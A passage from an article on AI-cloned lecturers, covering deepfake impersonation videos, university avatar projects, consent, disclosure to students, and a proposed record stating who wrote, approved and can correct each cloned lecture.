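These videos imitate Mearsheimer explaining international politics, which he really does in public, so they lack the strange request for money that might make a fraudulent phone call suspicious. In the Czech Republic, a fake video showed the astronomer Jiří Grygar talking about God and aliens. In *Falešný Jiří Grygar kázal na YouTube o Bohu a mimozemšťanech*, Slížek connects it with a wave of fakes made to earn advertising money. The subject might surprise people who know Grygar's work, but a mostly accurate fake lecture with one invented claim would be harder to notice.

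In *John Mearsheimer on His Fake AI Problem*, Mearsheimer asks viewers to try to tell the fakes from real videos. The listening experiments described earlier suggest that many will fail. Checking whether a video appears on the teacher's or university's own site is more reliable. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube has also added voice to the system that looks for AI copies of its creators. This should improve the system's matches, but it can only find fakes after someone uploads them.

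Universities could also misuse voice recordings they have permission to keep. At Imperial College London, the avatars of three business school professors came from existing recordings of their online teaching, according to the student newspaper Felix. One of the professors, Omar Merlo, speaks warmly of the project. But the same method would work without a teacher's help, and Joyner warns in the Fortune story that tools built from existing content without close collaboration may not represent the person faithfully. Harvard's teachers, by contrast, volunteered, gave interviews and continue to comment on their clones.

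Sources disagree about who should operate a clone. Gavoille recommends that only the teacher do so, because the teacher then keeps control of the content and remains responsible for it. The Georgia Tech workflow lets a producer replace a mistake once the teacher has recorded a consent script and signed a release form for the course. A teacher-only rule gives stronger protection, but it takes away much of a production team's help, and some teachers couldn't manage the software alone. Letting staff operate the clone is reasonable if the teacher approves each version before it reaches students.

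Failing to tell students about a clone carries a different risk. One student in Lyon recognised the voice as AI and was very unhappy about it. Most of the others didn't know, so their scores can't show how they would react to a labelled clone. Some might pay less attention, but students who discover a hidden clone halfway through a course may start to doubt the rest of it. None of these trials measured that effect.

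Cloning also gives people a new reason to doubt genuine recordings. Suppose a student complains about an insulting remark in a recorded lecture, and the lecturer replies that the remark must have been generated. This excuse is more believable at a university that routinely edits lectures with cloned voices. The university can refute it only by having kept the original recording and a list of every later change.

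### What a disclosure and approval record should state

"Made with AI" could describe a lecture with one corrected word or an entire course that the teacher has never seen. A useful record would answer separate questions about the words, the voice, the approval and the teacher's presence. For a Spanish version of the lecturer's talk on famine, it might look like this:

| The record should state | Example |
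|---|---|
| Who wrote the words | The lecturer wrote the English script, and a translation program produced the Spanish |
| Which parts are synthetic | The voice and mouth movements throughout |
| Who approved this version, and when | The lecturer approved the English on 3 September, and a named Spanish-speaking colleague checked the translation on 10 September |
| Whether the teacher is present | No, but a named tutor answers questions in Spanish every Thursday |
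| What use the teacher has agreed to | This course, in English and Spanish, until August 2028, with no new lessons after the lecturer leaves |
| Who corrects mistakes | The course director, at an address given in the record |

Students need only a short on-screen label, which could say "Translated by AI, in a cloned voice, checked by [colleague's name]" and link to the full record. For a corrected sentence, the label should appear while that sentence plays, and the record should give the sentence's start and end times and its original wording. Signing the file would protect the record from later changes.

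Approval should apply to one version only. If someone changes a sentence in the English script, the lecturer has to approve it again and the colleague has to check the new Spanish. Otherwise the lecturer's approval of an earlier draft could be applied to a lesson they would have rejected.

The agreement with the teacher should be more detailed than the public record and cover who can use the voice model, what happens when the teacher leaves or dies, and how the teacher can withdraw. Withdrawal must also apply to the company that made the clone. ElevenLabs, for example, can keep voice data for up to three years after the last interaction, although the teacher in the Lyon trial could ask for it to be deleted sooner. In the EUA article, Ebner and Schön add that universities should count making an avatar as part of a teacher's workload.

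A clone that answers questions needs a different kind of record, because nobody can approve an answer before a student asks the question. The record can list the model and course material behind the answers and state that the teacher hasn't checked them. The university can also store each answer and review a sample. Jo and colleagues' system already logs questions and answers, and one instructor asked for a summary of the ten most common questions. With such a list, the teacher could record answers personally to the questions that the clone handled badly.
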